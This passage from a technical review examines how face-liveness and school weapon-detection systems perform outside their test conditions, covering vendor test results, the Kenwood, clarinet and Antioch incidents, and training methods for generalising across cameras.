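- In office light, at 600 to 650 lux, a member of staff guided the volunteer and checked the picture.
- In low light, at 0 to 20 lux, the procedure was the same.
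- With automatic capture, the volunteer followed instructions on the screen, and an app checked the position and size of the face and took the picture itself.

All the volunteers did the automatic capture, and about half also did the other two. Nine commercial systems processed the pictures, and customers were already using eight of them. If a system returned no answer, that counted as a rejection. To meet the test's target, which was the RIVTD limit, a system had to stay below 3% on all three phones, so the table shows each system's BPCER on the phone where it did worst.

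| System | Office light | Low light | Automatic capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| B | 44% | 31% | 24% |
| C | 0% | 66% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 7% | 21% |
| E | 0% | 25% | 2% |
| F | 5% | 50% | 39% |
| G | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| H | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| I | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Systems below 3% | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

Systems C and G showed no difference in office light. In low light, C rejected 66% of genuine users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung, while G rejected at most 2% on any phone. A low-light test on the Samsung alone would have made C look almost acceptable.

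Across all systems and phones, mean BPCER was 4% in office light (median 0%), 14% in low light (median 4%) and 8% with automatic capture (median 2%). These averages are harder to interpret, partly because System B accounts for most of the office-light mean; the other eight systems average about 0.6%. The paper's statistical model, which gives each vendor and each phone its own base rate, predicts that a system with a BPCER of 1.4% in office light would reject 2.8% of genuine users with automatic capture, compared with the 5.4% in low light given earlier.

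System B performed worst in office light, where it rejected 44% of Samsung users although its vendor had aimed for 1%. The threshold clearly did not suit these images, though it may have suited the ones the vendor used to set it. NIST's method would have hidden this kind of failure because it adjusts the threshold to the test images.

Howard and colleagues conclude that error rates vary almost as much between phones as between vendors. This is somewhat exaggerated, since the variance between phones in their own model is less than half the variance between vendors. But they tested only three phones, and customers use thousands of models, so the true variation between phones could be larger.

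The test does not completely isolate the effect of automatic capture either. The light in that scenario was as bright as in the office scenario, but it was much warmer in colour and came more directly from the front. The app also cropped faces differently on the iPhone than on the other two phones. Some of the increase in error rates may therefore come from colour or cropping rather than the absence of staff. However, real customers use all sorts of lamps and apps, so an operator will face these changes together.

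About 317 people took part in the low-light scenario, so system G's 2% on its worst phone represents about six people. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.7% to 4%, so G, the only system to meet the target in every scenario, may not meet it with other users. Systems A and I failed in low light with 5% on one phone each, but their true rates could be close to 3%. The failures of B, C, E and F are far too large to be due to chance.

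The study included no attacks, so it can't show which of the nine systems is the most secure. A product that accepted everything would have had a perfect score. Howard and colleagues point out that an operator may loosen the threshold because honest users complain, which lets more attacks through even in good light.

The normal distributions used earlier show the size of this effect. Suppose bona fide scores have a mean of 0 and attack scores a mean of 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.2 gives a BPCER of 1.4% and an APCER of 3.6%. If low light adds 0.6 to the scores of live faces, BPCER rises to 5.5%. The operator can bring it back to 1.4% by raising the threshold to 2.8, but the system then misses 11.5% of attacks in ordinary office light. An attacker can also choose a dark room, and none of these tests measured how many attacks the systems would miss there.

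The team used its own capture app for all nine products. A vendor's app might brighten the screen to light the face or block picture-taking in the dark. The results therefore apply to companies that buy the detection software separately and feed it pictures from their own app, and may be too pessimistic for those that buy the complete product.

### What a conformance certificate covers

Most vendors advertise a letter from an accredited laboratory confirming that their product passed a presentation attack detection (PAD) test. Paravision's *Making Sense of DHS RIVR PAD in a World of iBeta* describes the procedure at iBeta, a laboratory whose tests are widely used in the industry. The vendor pays for the test, and the laboratory uses attacks at one of three levels of difficulty. The ISO/IEC 30107 standard defines how to measure errors but doesn't set the levels or a pass mark, so iBeta has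 chosen its own.

According to Paravision, a product passes only if it accepts none of the attacks, but its BPCER can often be as high as 15%, five times the limit in RIVTD. The public listing shows only that a product passed, so a buyer has to ask the vendor for its BPCER. Paravision has an interest in promoting RIVR, where it did well, but its own results also differ between tests. The company reports that its software made no errors of either kind in iBeta's Level 2 test, while its system in RIVR missed 1.7% of attacks. The two tests may have used different versions of the software, but differences in the attacks and conditions probably explain at least part of the gap.

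A result of zero missed attacks does not mean an error rate of zero. If the true miss rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

By the rule of three, the upper limit on a detector's miss rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n* after *n* attempts without a miss, so a laboratory would need about 3,000 such attempts to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

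Laboratory attempts are rarely independent, and they usually cover several attack types. If the 300 attempts consist of 50 with each of six types, the upper limit for any one type is about 6%. If the tester made just one mask or print of each type and presented it 50 times, there may be only six independent trials, which raises the upper limit to 39%. Larger tests have the same problem. NIST had 207 pictures of silicone masks, so even the algorithm that missed none of them could have a true miss rate of 1.4%, or more if the pictures show only a few masks.

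These limits also apply only to the attack types, phones and lighting that the laboratory tested, so they don't cover an attacker who makes a better mask. A certificate still helps exclude products that fail on known attacks, such as the RIVTD product that missed 88% of photo and screen attacks.

Biometric Update's overview of RIVTD reports that NIST's digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, include a recommendation from the DHS tests to choose systems with error rates below 10%. That recommendation applies to software that checks identity documents, so a product that meets it may still have a poor face PAD system.

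None of these figures covers injection attacks, which bypass the camera. Ngan and colleagues explain that these attacks are a particular concern on personal devices, where the software can't easily tell a virtual camera from the physical one. An injected video need not contain paper texture, screen fringes or any other trace of a physical fake. A system could therefore stop every mask and photo in a PAD test and still accept a forged video, so a buyer needs separate evidence that the product can verify the source of its images.

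## What happens when weapon-detection cameras are installed in real buildings?

A school buying weapon-detection software has far less public evidence to go on than a bank buying face-verification software. Companies such as Omnilert and ZeroEyes connect their software to a building's existing surveillance cameras. Omnilert told Undark magazine that its product runs in more than 600 schools (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*). Much of what outsiders know about these products comes from incidents reported in the news.

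### From a video frame to a police call

The software runs an object detector on frames from the live video, much as X-ray software does on scans of bags. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across domains, lists three things a detector must still do when the domain changes: propose a box around each relevant object, compute features that separate the classes, and give confidence values that match its chance of being right. If the detector proposes no box around a distant pistol, no later stage can recover the pistol. It raises a false alarm if an umbrella's features resemble a rifle's.

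When the confidence value passes the threshold, the software sends the image to a person. The Las Vegas television station KTNV reports that ZeroEyes employs its own reviewers, who decide whether the object is a threat before they notify the school and the police. ZeroEyes promises in a brochure that alerts will arrive within three to five seconds, which leaves little time for the review.

In Baltimore County, Maryland, two groups review each alert. Omnilert's staff look at the image first, according to a lawsuit described below. The school district's safety office then validates or cancels the alert, and only a validated alert should go to the police. But Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes".

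### Distance, light and everyday objects

Public training images usually show a gun much more clearly than a ceiling camera does. *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance* (2020) notes that most of these images show a weapon in profile, filling the picture, against a plain background. *A Dataset and System for Real-Time Gun Detection in Surveillance Video* (2021) took many of its images from a website about firearms in films, where the lighting and framing often help the audience notice the gun.

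Training a classifier mostly on pictures with white backgrounds can lead to shortcut learning. In *Automatic Handgun Detection Alarm in Videos Using Deep Learning* (2017), one classifier missed 206 of 304 pistols and raised 11 false alarms. In most of the false alarms, it treated a white background as part of the pistol, because most of its training examples had white backgrounds.

The farther a gun is from the camera, the fewer pixels it occupies. Suppose a camera delivers frames 1,920 pixels wide and covers a strip 96 feet wide at the far end of a car park. That is 20 pixels per foot, so a seven-inch pistol there is about 12 pixels long. Many detectors then shrink the frame. *Real-Time Threat Detection from Surveillance Cameras using Machine Learning* (2026), for example, resizes every picture to 640 by 640 pixels, which would leave the pistol about four pixels long.

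In 2022, the school district EUSD tested Omnilert on its own cameras, with officers carrying weapons in view. *Omnilert Gun Detection Test Performed 08/31/2022* reports no detections from one car-park camera. The tester found this understandable for a rifle at about 20 pixels per foot, but another officer had held up his drawn weapon well within the advertised range. Testing at that site began at 6 a.m., before full daylight, so poor light may have contributed. The test is also four years old, and the product may have improved since.

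Many guns are dark, which makes them harder to detect in poor light. The trade magazine Campus Security Today (2026) advises schools to light outdoor areas well at night so that the software can detect dark grey and black guns. Developers often simulate lighting changes by altering their training images. *An efficient hybrid CNN–transformer framework for real-time weapon detection and face recognition* varies brightness by up to 20% in either direction. This range probably covers little of the difference between a classroom at noon and a car park at night, where the camera also adds noise.

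Buildings also contain many objects that look like weapons at low resolution. The baseline detector in *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance* (2025) mistook an infrared thermometer and a mobile phone for guns. Its average precision was 0.410 overall and lower for small objects, for which the paper reports both 0.153 and 0.209.

Developers can add pictures of harmless objects to the training data. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) includes images of smartphones, banknotes, wallets and cards, and penalises the detector during training for classifying any of them as a weapon. This should reduce false alarms on those four kinds of object, but it may not do so for others, such as clarinets.

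Weapons also vary from place to place. According to *Real-Time Threat Detection*, public datasets represent Indian public places poorly and mainly contain guns and knives. The paper adds blunt weapons, which detectors trained on those datasets would not have seen. But its new footage covers only 15 scenes and was filmed with a smartphone, so it differs from fixed surveillance camera video.

### Why research scores don't transfer to a new building

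A cross-site test measures how well a detector trained on footage from some buildings works on footage from others. Results from such tests are much harder to find for surveillance cameras than cross-scanner results are for baggage X-rays, and recent papers report high scores from easier tests.

*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework* reports a precision of 94.3% (the share of detections that are correct) and a recall of 90.2% (the share of weapons the detector finds). Its test images come from the same two collections as its training images. The hybrid framework's dataset has 1,310 original pictures, split into 917 for training, 196 for validation and 197 for testing. The developers checked for near-duplicates across the three groups, which removes one cause of inflated scores. Neither test measures how performance changes in a new building.

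*CCTV-Gun* (2023) combines two datasets of staged attacks with 1,616 frames from recordings of real robberies and shootings. These could be used for a harder test, in which a detector is trained on the staged scenes and tested on the real crimes. The detector would face new places, more natural behaviour and a resolution of only 320 by 240 pixels, so a low score would not show which change was responsible. Newer methods have not removed the underlying difficulty. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) still lists low video quality, tiny guns, varying light and similar-looking objects as obstacles.

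### A bag of crisps at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting for a ride home outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. Omnilert's software flagged one of them, a 16-year-old with a bag of crisps, as possibly carrying a gun. The district gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police liaison review and cancel it |
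| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several individuals on 17 November 2026. The complaint alleges that officers, many with guns drawn, ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

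The false alarm and the police response had different causes. The complaint alleges that the software reported 90% confidence and that Omnilert's reviewers approved the image. The company said that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded instead that the software had reacted to the position and angle of the student's hand, according to the Baltimore news outlet The Banner. Investigators described an unidentified item that extended slightly beyond his fingers, near hip or pocket level.

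Both explanations could be true, because a detector can use the hand, the object and the light together. A shortage of similar scenes in the training data may have contributed, but confirming that would require examining the training data or running a test that varied the bag, the hand and the light separately.

The district's reviewers had canceled the alert by 7:06 p.m., but the police came because the principal did not notice the cancellation. She had opened the alert from a text message and enlarged the image on her phone, which the inspector general found could cause a user to overlook the cancellation message. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and hold training twice a year. The district said it would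 adopt the recommendations.

CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert maintains the system "operated as designed". This is defensible if "the system" means software that passes doubtful images to people. But the district's design also requires that a cancelled alert go no further, and that part failed. A better procedure would have prevented this mistake with the same detector, though a better detector would give people fewer chances to make one.

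The inspector general also found no bias, reasoning that the software analyses objects, not race or gender. The student's grandfather still believes race played a part. Software with no information about race can still make more errors for one group, for instance if skin colour affects the contrast between a hand and a dark object, so the inspector general's reasoning does not rule out bias. False-alarm rates for each group would be better evidence.

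### A clarinet that passed human review

Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that ZeroEyes' software mistook a student's clarinet for a gun at Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida. The company's analysts should have dismissed the image, but the alert went through and the school locked down. The review itself failed in this case, whereas in Baltimore County the district's reviewers caught the error but the cancellation went unnoticed.

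According to Jacobs, ZeroEyes trains its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm. That variety helps the software detect unusual guns but does little to help it tell which long, dark objects are harmless. The principal afterwards asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student had held the clarinet like a gun. If so, even a careful person may have found the image ambiguous.

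Human review is not an independent second test, because the reviewer looks at the same image as the detector, and a shadow or a lack of pixels can mislead both. A longer clip or a view from another camera would add information but take longer to check.

### A gun outside the cameras' view at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student fired ten shots within 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. He killed a 16-year-old student, wounded another and then killed himself. Omnilert's system was active but raised no alarm before the shooting.

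Omnilert told Undark that the location had cameras, but that the gun did not appear in view of any camera running the detection software. If so, the failure was a gap in coverage, not distribution shift, and neither better training nor a lower threshold could have helped, because the detector received no image of the gun. Omnilert has since recommended that schools run the software on all eligible cameras where feasible.

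A lawsuit by one of the injured students complicates this account. According to NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company*, the complaint quotes a school district spokesman as saying the shooter "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". That could mean that a camera filmed the gun at too low a resolution, which might be covariate shift. However, Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* quotes a district spokesperson who said the system's success depends on where a weapon is visible, which is closer to the company's version. Omnilert has an interest in blaming camera coverage, but its account is also the more specific one.

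A detector's recall doesn't account for areas the cameras miss. If a detector finds 90% of the guns that appear on camera and the cameras cover 60% of the places where a gun might appear, the school can expect to detect 54% of guns. Delay also limits the benefit. If the Antioch shooter drew his gun only when he was about to fire, an alert three to five seconds later would have arrived during the shooting.

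### Why nearly every alert can be false

As in the border gate example, most alarms are false when real threats are rare, and guns in schools are very rare. A hypothetical school district's cameras might produce ten million short clips a year, one of which shows a real gun. If the software detects 90% of guns and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless clips, it will raise about 100 false alarms a year and an average of 0.9 real ones, so about 0.9% of alerts (0.9/100.9) will be real.

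The first row of the table shows the same software on a balanced test set. The last row adds a reviewer who dismisses 95% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real ones.

| Invented case | Clips with a gun | Clips without | Real alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test | 100,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 1 | 99.999% |
| School district, one year | 1 | 9,999,999 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |
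| The same, after review | 1 | 9,999,999 | 0.86 | 5 | 15% |

This is pure label shift. Precision falls from nearly 100% to under 1% even though only the proportion of guns has changed. The reviewer helps considerably, but about six in seven of the remaining alerts are false.

A school therefore can't use the 94.3% precision reported in *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework* to predict how many of its alerts will be real. About 80% of the paper's 2,191 test images contain a weapon, which leaves only 444 that don't. Even if the detector had raised no false alarms on those 444, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.7% by the rule of three, or up to 67,000 false alarms a year in the invented district. To support a rate of one per 100,000, a tester would need to run the detector on about 300,000 independent harmless clips without a false alarm.

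### What the companies publish

The most useful published figures come from Baltimore County, where the inspector general found that staff had received thousands of alerts since the district bought the software in 2023 and that fewer than 1% required a call to the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes this as 99% false positives, but an alert triggered by a toy gun or a police officer's own pistol can be correct about the object and still need no police response. If Omnilert's staff approve every alert before forwarding it, as the complaint says they did at Kenwood, then over 99% of the alerts that passed their review did not need the police.

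The same figures are compatible with a very low error rate per frame. The inspector general counted 9,500 cameras, while the district says "over 7,000". If "thousands" means 5,000 alerts, the system produced about one alert for every two cameras over roughly two years. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a low error rate even though nearly all the alerts are useless to a principal.

ZeroEyes told KTNV in November 2026 that it had sent clients about 4,000 alerts that year, and that more than 160, or about 4%, had led police to apprehend someone. The 4% does not measure the system's precision, because an apprehension does not prove that there was a gun, and police may fail to find a person who had one. The company also told Undark that it had identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", without separating the two. Whether detecting a fake gun counts as a success depends on the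 school's policy.

Neither figure gives a miss rate. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a system that identified six real firearms in one district. This is evidence that detection can work, but nobody knows how many guns the cameras filmed without triggering an alert. Staged trials like EUSD's can measure misses, but they have to be fairly large because a detector that finds a gun in 30 out of 30 independent trials could still miss up to 10% of guns.

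The companies' marketing is more confident than these data justify. ZeroEyes advertises "unmatched accuracy" in its brochure, but its *Trusted by Design* says that systems without human review often fail under real conditions. Omnilert says training on real images lets software distinguish guns from tools, phones and umbrellas. The Antioch complaint alleges that, after the shooting, Omnilert removed phrases such as "unparalleled reliability" from its website and added warnings about false alerts.

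ZeroEyes also advertises a designation under the SAFETY Act, a US Department of Homeland Security programme. In an announcement carried by Defense and Munitions, the company says that full designation requires thorough testing and protects customers from certain liability claims after acts of terrorism. A buyer could reasonably take the designation as a sign that somebody has examined the product, but it does not replace published error rates.

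Jacobs reports that there are few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes, and that the company has released little public data on accuracy, false alarms or confirmed interventions. The Florida district, which pays $250,000 for the service, gave reporters no figures on confirmed threats. The ACLU, a US civil-liberties organisation, argues that the public and policymakers can't judge such products without knowing their false-positive and false-negative rates. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but that nobody yet knows how well they work in the real world.

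Miss rates are hard to measure, so vendors have some excuse for not publishing them. False-alarm rates are much easier to measure. ZeroEyes' reviewers judge every image the software flags, so the company could count how many they dismiss and publish the number per camera per year.

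## Which training methods reduce the loss, and by how much?

Weapon-detection companies publish too little to show whether a change in training helped, so the public evidence on remedies comes mostly from face presentation attack detection (PAD) and forged-media detection. A fair comparison changes only the training method, but few papers keep the network, the data and the rule for choosing a checkpoint all the same.

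### Feature alignment

A classifier can't rely on the camera if the camera leaves no trace in the features it receives. Domain-adversarial training (DANN), which Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues introduced, tries to bring this about by training three parts together. A network φ turns each picture into features. A classifier β uses the features to separate live faces from attacks, and another classifier, δ, uses them to guess which dataset the picture came from. The objective is

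minimise over φ and β, maximise over δ: L_label(φ, β) − μ · L_domain(φ, δ)

L_label is the error in classifying live versus attack, L_domain is the error in predicting the dataset, and μ is a weight. Training adjusts δ to predict the dataset more accurately, while adjusting φ to make those predictions fail. If this works perfectly, the features have the same distribution in every training dataset.

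That does not guarantee that features from a new camera will have the same distribution. Sun and colleagues plotted the features of a DANN model and still saw a gap between the domains, especially for the unseen test dataset.

Alignment can also cause errors when the proportion of attacks differs between datasets. Suppose attacks make up 50% of one dataset and 80% of another. If the features have identical distributions, the classifier flags the same share of pictures in both. If it flags 50%, for example, it misclassifies at least 30% of the second dataset. Whatever share it flags, the two error rates add up to at least 30%. Developers can avoid this by drawing equal numbers of live faces and attacks from each dataset, but only if they have labels.

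### SA-FAS: one boundary for every dataset

SA-FAS, Sun and colleagues' method, keeps the datasets apart in feature space but requires the same boundary between live faces and attacks to be the best one for each dataset.

Suppose a picture has two features, sharpness and paper texture. In a dataset filmed with an old webcam, live faces lie around (1, 1) and attacks around (1, 3). In a newer dataset, live faces lie around (5, 1) and attacks around (7, 3), because the researchers filmed the attacks with a better camera. The line halfway between the classes is texture = 2 for the old dataset and sharpness + texture = 8 for the new one. A system that used the second line would accept every attack in the old dataset. It would also reject a live face at (9, 1), filmed with an even sharper phone camera.

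SA-FAS changes the features until the direction from live to attack is the same in both datasets. If the newer attacks moved to (5, 3), texture = 2 would be the best line for both datasets, and it would also accept the live face at (9, 1).

With *E* training datasets, a classifier βₑ for each, and *R*ₑ as the error on dataset *e*, the objective is

minimise over φ and all βₑ: (1/*E*) · Σₑ *R*ₑ(φ, βₑ) + λ · L_sep(φ)

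on condition that each βₑ is the best classifier for its own dataset and that all the βₑ end up the same. The separation term L_sep adds up, over all pictures *i*,

−(1/|*S*(*i*)|) · Σ_{*j* in *S*(*i*)} log [exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ⱼ / τ) / Σ_{*t* ≠ *i*} exp(*z*ᵢ · *z*ₜ / τ)]

Here *z*ᵢ is the picture's feature vector, scaled to length 1, and *S*(*i*) is the set of other pictures with the same label from the same dataset. The constant τ controls how sharply the term distinguishes near pictures from distant ones. The term is small when a picture lies close to its own group and far from the rest, so live faces from two datasets form separate clusters.

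After 20 passes through the data, each training step also moves each classifier βₑ 0.5% of the way towards the most distant of the other datasets' classifiers. If nothing pulled two classifiers apart, the gap between them would shrink to about 37% of its size in 100 steps. The finished detector averages the scores of all the classifiers.

Sun and colleagues compared the parts of their method with other techniques on the four-dataset MICO protocol. All versions used the same small network, ResNet-18, and the scores are averaged over the last ten epochs rather than taken from the best snapshots.

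| Training method | Added to plain training | HTER |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 17.2% |
| DANN | Makes datasets hard to tell apart | 17.9% |
| VREx | Penalises unequal error rates across datasets | 25.0% |
| IRM-v1 | Penalises a shared classifier that isn't the best for each dataset | 17.4% |
| Separation only | Clusters by label and dataset | 17.0% |
| Common boundary only | Draws the classifiers together | 15.6% |
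| SA-FAS | Separation and common boundary | 14.3% |

SA-FAS has about a sixth less error than plain training. The common boundary accounts for more than half of the gain, and separation alone does almost nothing. DANN does no better than plain training and may do no worse, because scores typically varied by about a percentage point between epochs. VREx is clearly worse than plain training, possibly because it can reduce its penalty by doing worse on easy datasets. For example, error rates of 8%, 8% and 8% are more equal than 2%, 2% and 8%.

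This is the fairest comparison of these methods, but it uses only four target datasets and one old network. Le and Woo later reported 12.5% at convergence for GAC-FAS, but its improvement on SA-FAS is too small to establish with four tests. More recent papers compare complete systems, each with its own network, so they don't show whether a common boundary would still gain three points on a modern network.

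SA-FAS also assumes that similar attacks change a live face in a similar way on every camera, and Sun and colleagues restrict their work to printed and replayed attacks. A silicone mask may change the features in a different direction, so a boundary that separates live faces from prints and replays might not detect it.

### Large pretrained networks

Newer detectors are usually backbones, large networks already trained on general images, that have been fine-tuned on faces. In a 2026 benchmark, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned 15 backbones in the same way and tested them on MICO. The best was a version of Meta's DINOv2, with an average AUC of 96.3%. DINOv2 learned from unlabelled images by matching its outputs for different views of the same image. This version has "registers", extra inputs where the network can store information about the whole image. Without them, it tends to store this information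 in background patches, which distort its attention.

The paper concludes that backbones trained without class labels generally do better. Their average AUC is 93.4%, compared with 88.2% for those trained with labels. But two weak models, both versions of DeiT, account for most of the difference. Without them, the average for label-trained backbones rises to 91.9%. Swin Transformer, which was trained with labels, reaches 95.5%, above both CLIP (95.4%) and DINOv3 (95.1%), which were trained without them.

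Feng and colleagues then improved the training of their best backbone. They used the simulated printing and screen effects described earlier, pasted patches of live faces into attack pictures, and trained the network to classify each patch as well as the whole picture. AUC rose from 96.3% to 97.7%.

The table compares this detector with other current systems. The last column gives the mean HTER on CASIA-FASD and OULU-NPU after training on only MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack. The scores come from different papers, and several are for the best snapshot, so small differences mean little.

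| System | Approach | HTER, three training datasets | HTER, two training datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-FAS | Common boundary | 7.8% | – |
| DiVT-M | Transformer with domain-invariant features | 7.1% | 21.9% |
| DiffFAS-V | Diffusion models | 6.9% | 15.6% |
| GAC-FAS | Gradient alignment | 6.5% | 17.4% |
| Feng and colleagues | DINOv2 with registers | 7.6% | 10.2% |
| FLIP | CLIP with text descriptions | 3.0% | – |
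| CFPL | CLIP with learned text prompts | 3.0% | – |
| I-FAS | CLIP encoder and language model | 1.3% | – |
| TAR-FAS | Language model with image tools | 1.3% | – |

With three training datasets, the DINOv2 detector does no better than the specialised methods on HTER. Its average AUC is the highest of any system without a text component, but only by 0.2 points. With two training datasets, its error is about a third lower than the best specialised method's in the table. General pretraining seems to help most when the face data are too uniform for the detector to learn what varies between cameras. The improved training may also have contributed.

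The systems that use text do much better on MICO. FLIP trains CLIP to match each picture with a description such as "This is a spoof face". Its average AUC is 99.2%, whereas the benchmark's CLIP network, which had ordinary fine-tuning, reaches 95.4%. The image encoder alone doesn't explain FLIP's result, although the two papers also differ in other aspects of training. FLIP can encode its descriptions in advance, so at run time it needs only its 86-million-parameter image encoder, compared with about 3.1 billion parameters for I-FAS.

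Adding text to training does not solve the problem of limited training data. When Zhang and colleagues trained FLIP on CelebA-Spoof alone and tested it on eleven other datasets, its average half total error rate (HTER) was 18.7%, only slightly better than the 21.1% of a large vision transformer that did not use text.

### Varied sources and paired fakes

More pictures from the same cameras teach a detector little about other cameras. Suppose each dataset shifts the scores of live faces by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and individual faces vary around that by another 1. A developer who uses *M* datasets with *n* faces each can estimate the typical live score with a variance of

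1/*M* + 1/(*M* · *n*)

For three datasets with 1,000 faces each, this is 0.334. Increasing each dataset to 100,000 faces lowers it only to 0.333. Using thirty datasets with 100 faces each, which keeps the total at 3,000 faces, lowers it to 0.034, about a tenth of the original value.

Research on ScaleDF, a large deepfake collection, supports this. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *LOGER* that the research found that variety in the data drives generalization more than quantity does, and that error falls as a power of variety. Error is then proportional to *M*^(−*b*), where *M* is the number of sources. If *b* were 0.3, ten times as many sources would halve the error, and a hundred times as many would quarter it. Adding variety therefore keeps reducing error, but each further halving requires more new sources than the last.

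Wu and colleagues built their own system on this principle. They trained most of its five models on about 21,000 pictures each, mostly sampled at random from a pool of some 700,000 from several collections. The system came second in a 2026 competition on detecting degraded deepfakes. It also averaged an AUC of 92.6% on five datasets, compared with 90.4% for an earlier detector, Effort. But Effort is a single model trained only on FaceForensics++, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

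The choice of fakes matters as well. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) tested whether it helps to train on fakes alongside the real videos they were made from. They drew 20 paired and 20 unpaired training sets from FaceForensics++. All the sets had the same real videos and the same number of fakes, but only the paired sets included the original of every fake.

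Models trained on paired sets had a higher AUC on validation videos from other datasets than models trained on unpaired sets. Unpaired training led to faster overfitting, and the pattern was the same with other backbones and training sets. The main paper shows the difference as curves but doesn't give a number for it.

Pairing works because it removes some shortcuts. If a real video and its fake share the same kitchen, person, lighting and original camera, recognising any of these can't reduce the training error. Pairing does not remove differences that the forgery software adds to every fake, such as a second round of compression, so developers also have to process both classes the same way.

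A model trained only on recent fakes, from the 2025 dataset DeepSpeak v2, did poorly on several older datasets, while one trained on FaceForensics++, from 2019, often did as well or better even on recent ones. The paper attributes this to more diverse forgeries in the older set, but it counts four generators in FaceForensics++ and six in DeepSpeak v2. The variety of the original videos, or the pairing, may have mattered more.

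### How much of the network to train

Yermakov and colleagues' detector, GenD, changes very little of its backbone. A normalisation layer rescales each feature as

*y* = γ · (*x* − mean) / standard deviation + *b*

and GenD trains only the values of γ and *b* in these layers, plus a final classifier. These make up about 0.03% of the parameters. The table gives average AUC over 14 deepfake datasets, after training on FaceForensics++.

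| Trained part | CLIP | Perception Encoder | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final classifier only | 76.0% | 70.7% | 74.9% |
| With normalisation layers | 90.3% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| With extra terms that spread out the features | 91.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |

Almost all of the gain comes from the normalisation layers, and the backbones end up nearly equal. Training only the final classifier is similar to the approach behind UFD, the detector that flagged almost every genuine picture in Deepfake-Eval-2024 as fake.

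Training every parameter made the model overfit immediately, and its results on the validation videos did not improve. By contrast, Wu and colleagues train nearly all of their models in full because partial training seemed to miss traces of forgery. Castaneda and colleagues also got better results by training the whole network. The difference may be due to the data. A network with 300 million trainable parameters can memorise the few thousand videos in FaceForensics++, but memorising is less useful when the pictures come from many sources.

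GenD's lead over rival methods is less certain than the gains from its individual components. With the CLIP backbone, GenD averages 91.2% across the 14 test datasets, and Effort averages 88.5% with the same backbone. But Yermakov and colleagues took their validation videos from other portions of four of those datasets. GenD leads Effort by 6.9 points on those four (86.3% against 79.4%) and by 0.9 points on the other ten (93.1% against 92.2%). Three of the four are also among the newest and hardest, which leaves more room for improvement, so access to similar validation videos may explain only part of the larger lead there.

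### Does written reasoning improve accuracy?

Multimodal language models can describe the evidence in a face image before classifying it. TAR-FAS, by Zhang and colleagues, first gives a quick answer. It can then apply tools to the image and use the results to answer again. One tool enlarges part of the face, and others show fine texture, edges or repeating patterns, such as the moiré fringes of a screen.

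The model has about eight billion parameters and is trained in three stages. It first learns to classify faces and describe them in a sentence. It then learns to use the tools by training on about 16,000 worked examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it for correct answers and for using several different tools.

In the eleven-dataset test, TAR-FAS has an average HTER of 7.5%, compared with 11.3% for I-FAS. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the three mask collections and WMCA, where the average falls from 18.3% to 8.3%. On the other seven datasets, it falls only from 7.3% to 7.1%. TAR-FAS is worse on three of those, including SiW, where its HTER is 8.4%, compared with 4.0% for I-FAS. The systems also use different language models, so the improvement can't all be attributed to reasoning.

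The quick answer gives a fairer comparison, because the same trained model produces both answers. Its average HTER is 10.5%, and the answer after investigation brings this down to 7.5%. The investigation therefore does improve accuracy. But the model receives new images during it, and these seem to matter more than the text:

| Tools available | Average HTER |
|---|---|
| Enlargement only | 10.6% |
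| Enlargement and texture | 9.9% |
| Enlargement and repeating patterns | 9.6% |
| Enlargement and structure, such as edges | 8.7% |
| All | 7.5% |

With enlargement alone, the model still writes out its reasoning, but its error roughly matches that of the full system's quick answer. Each row is a separately trained model, so small differences could be due to chance.

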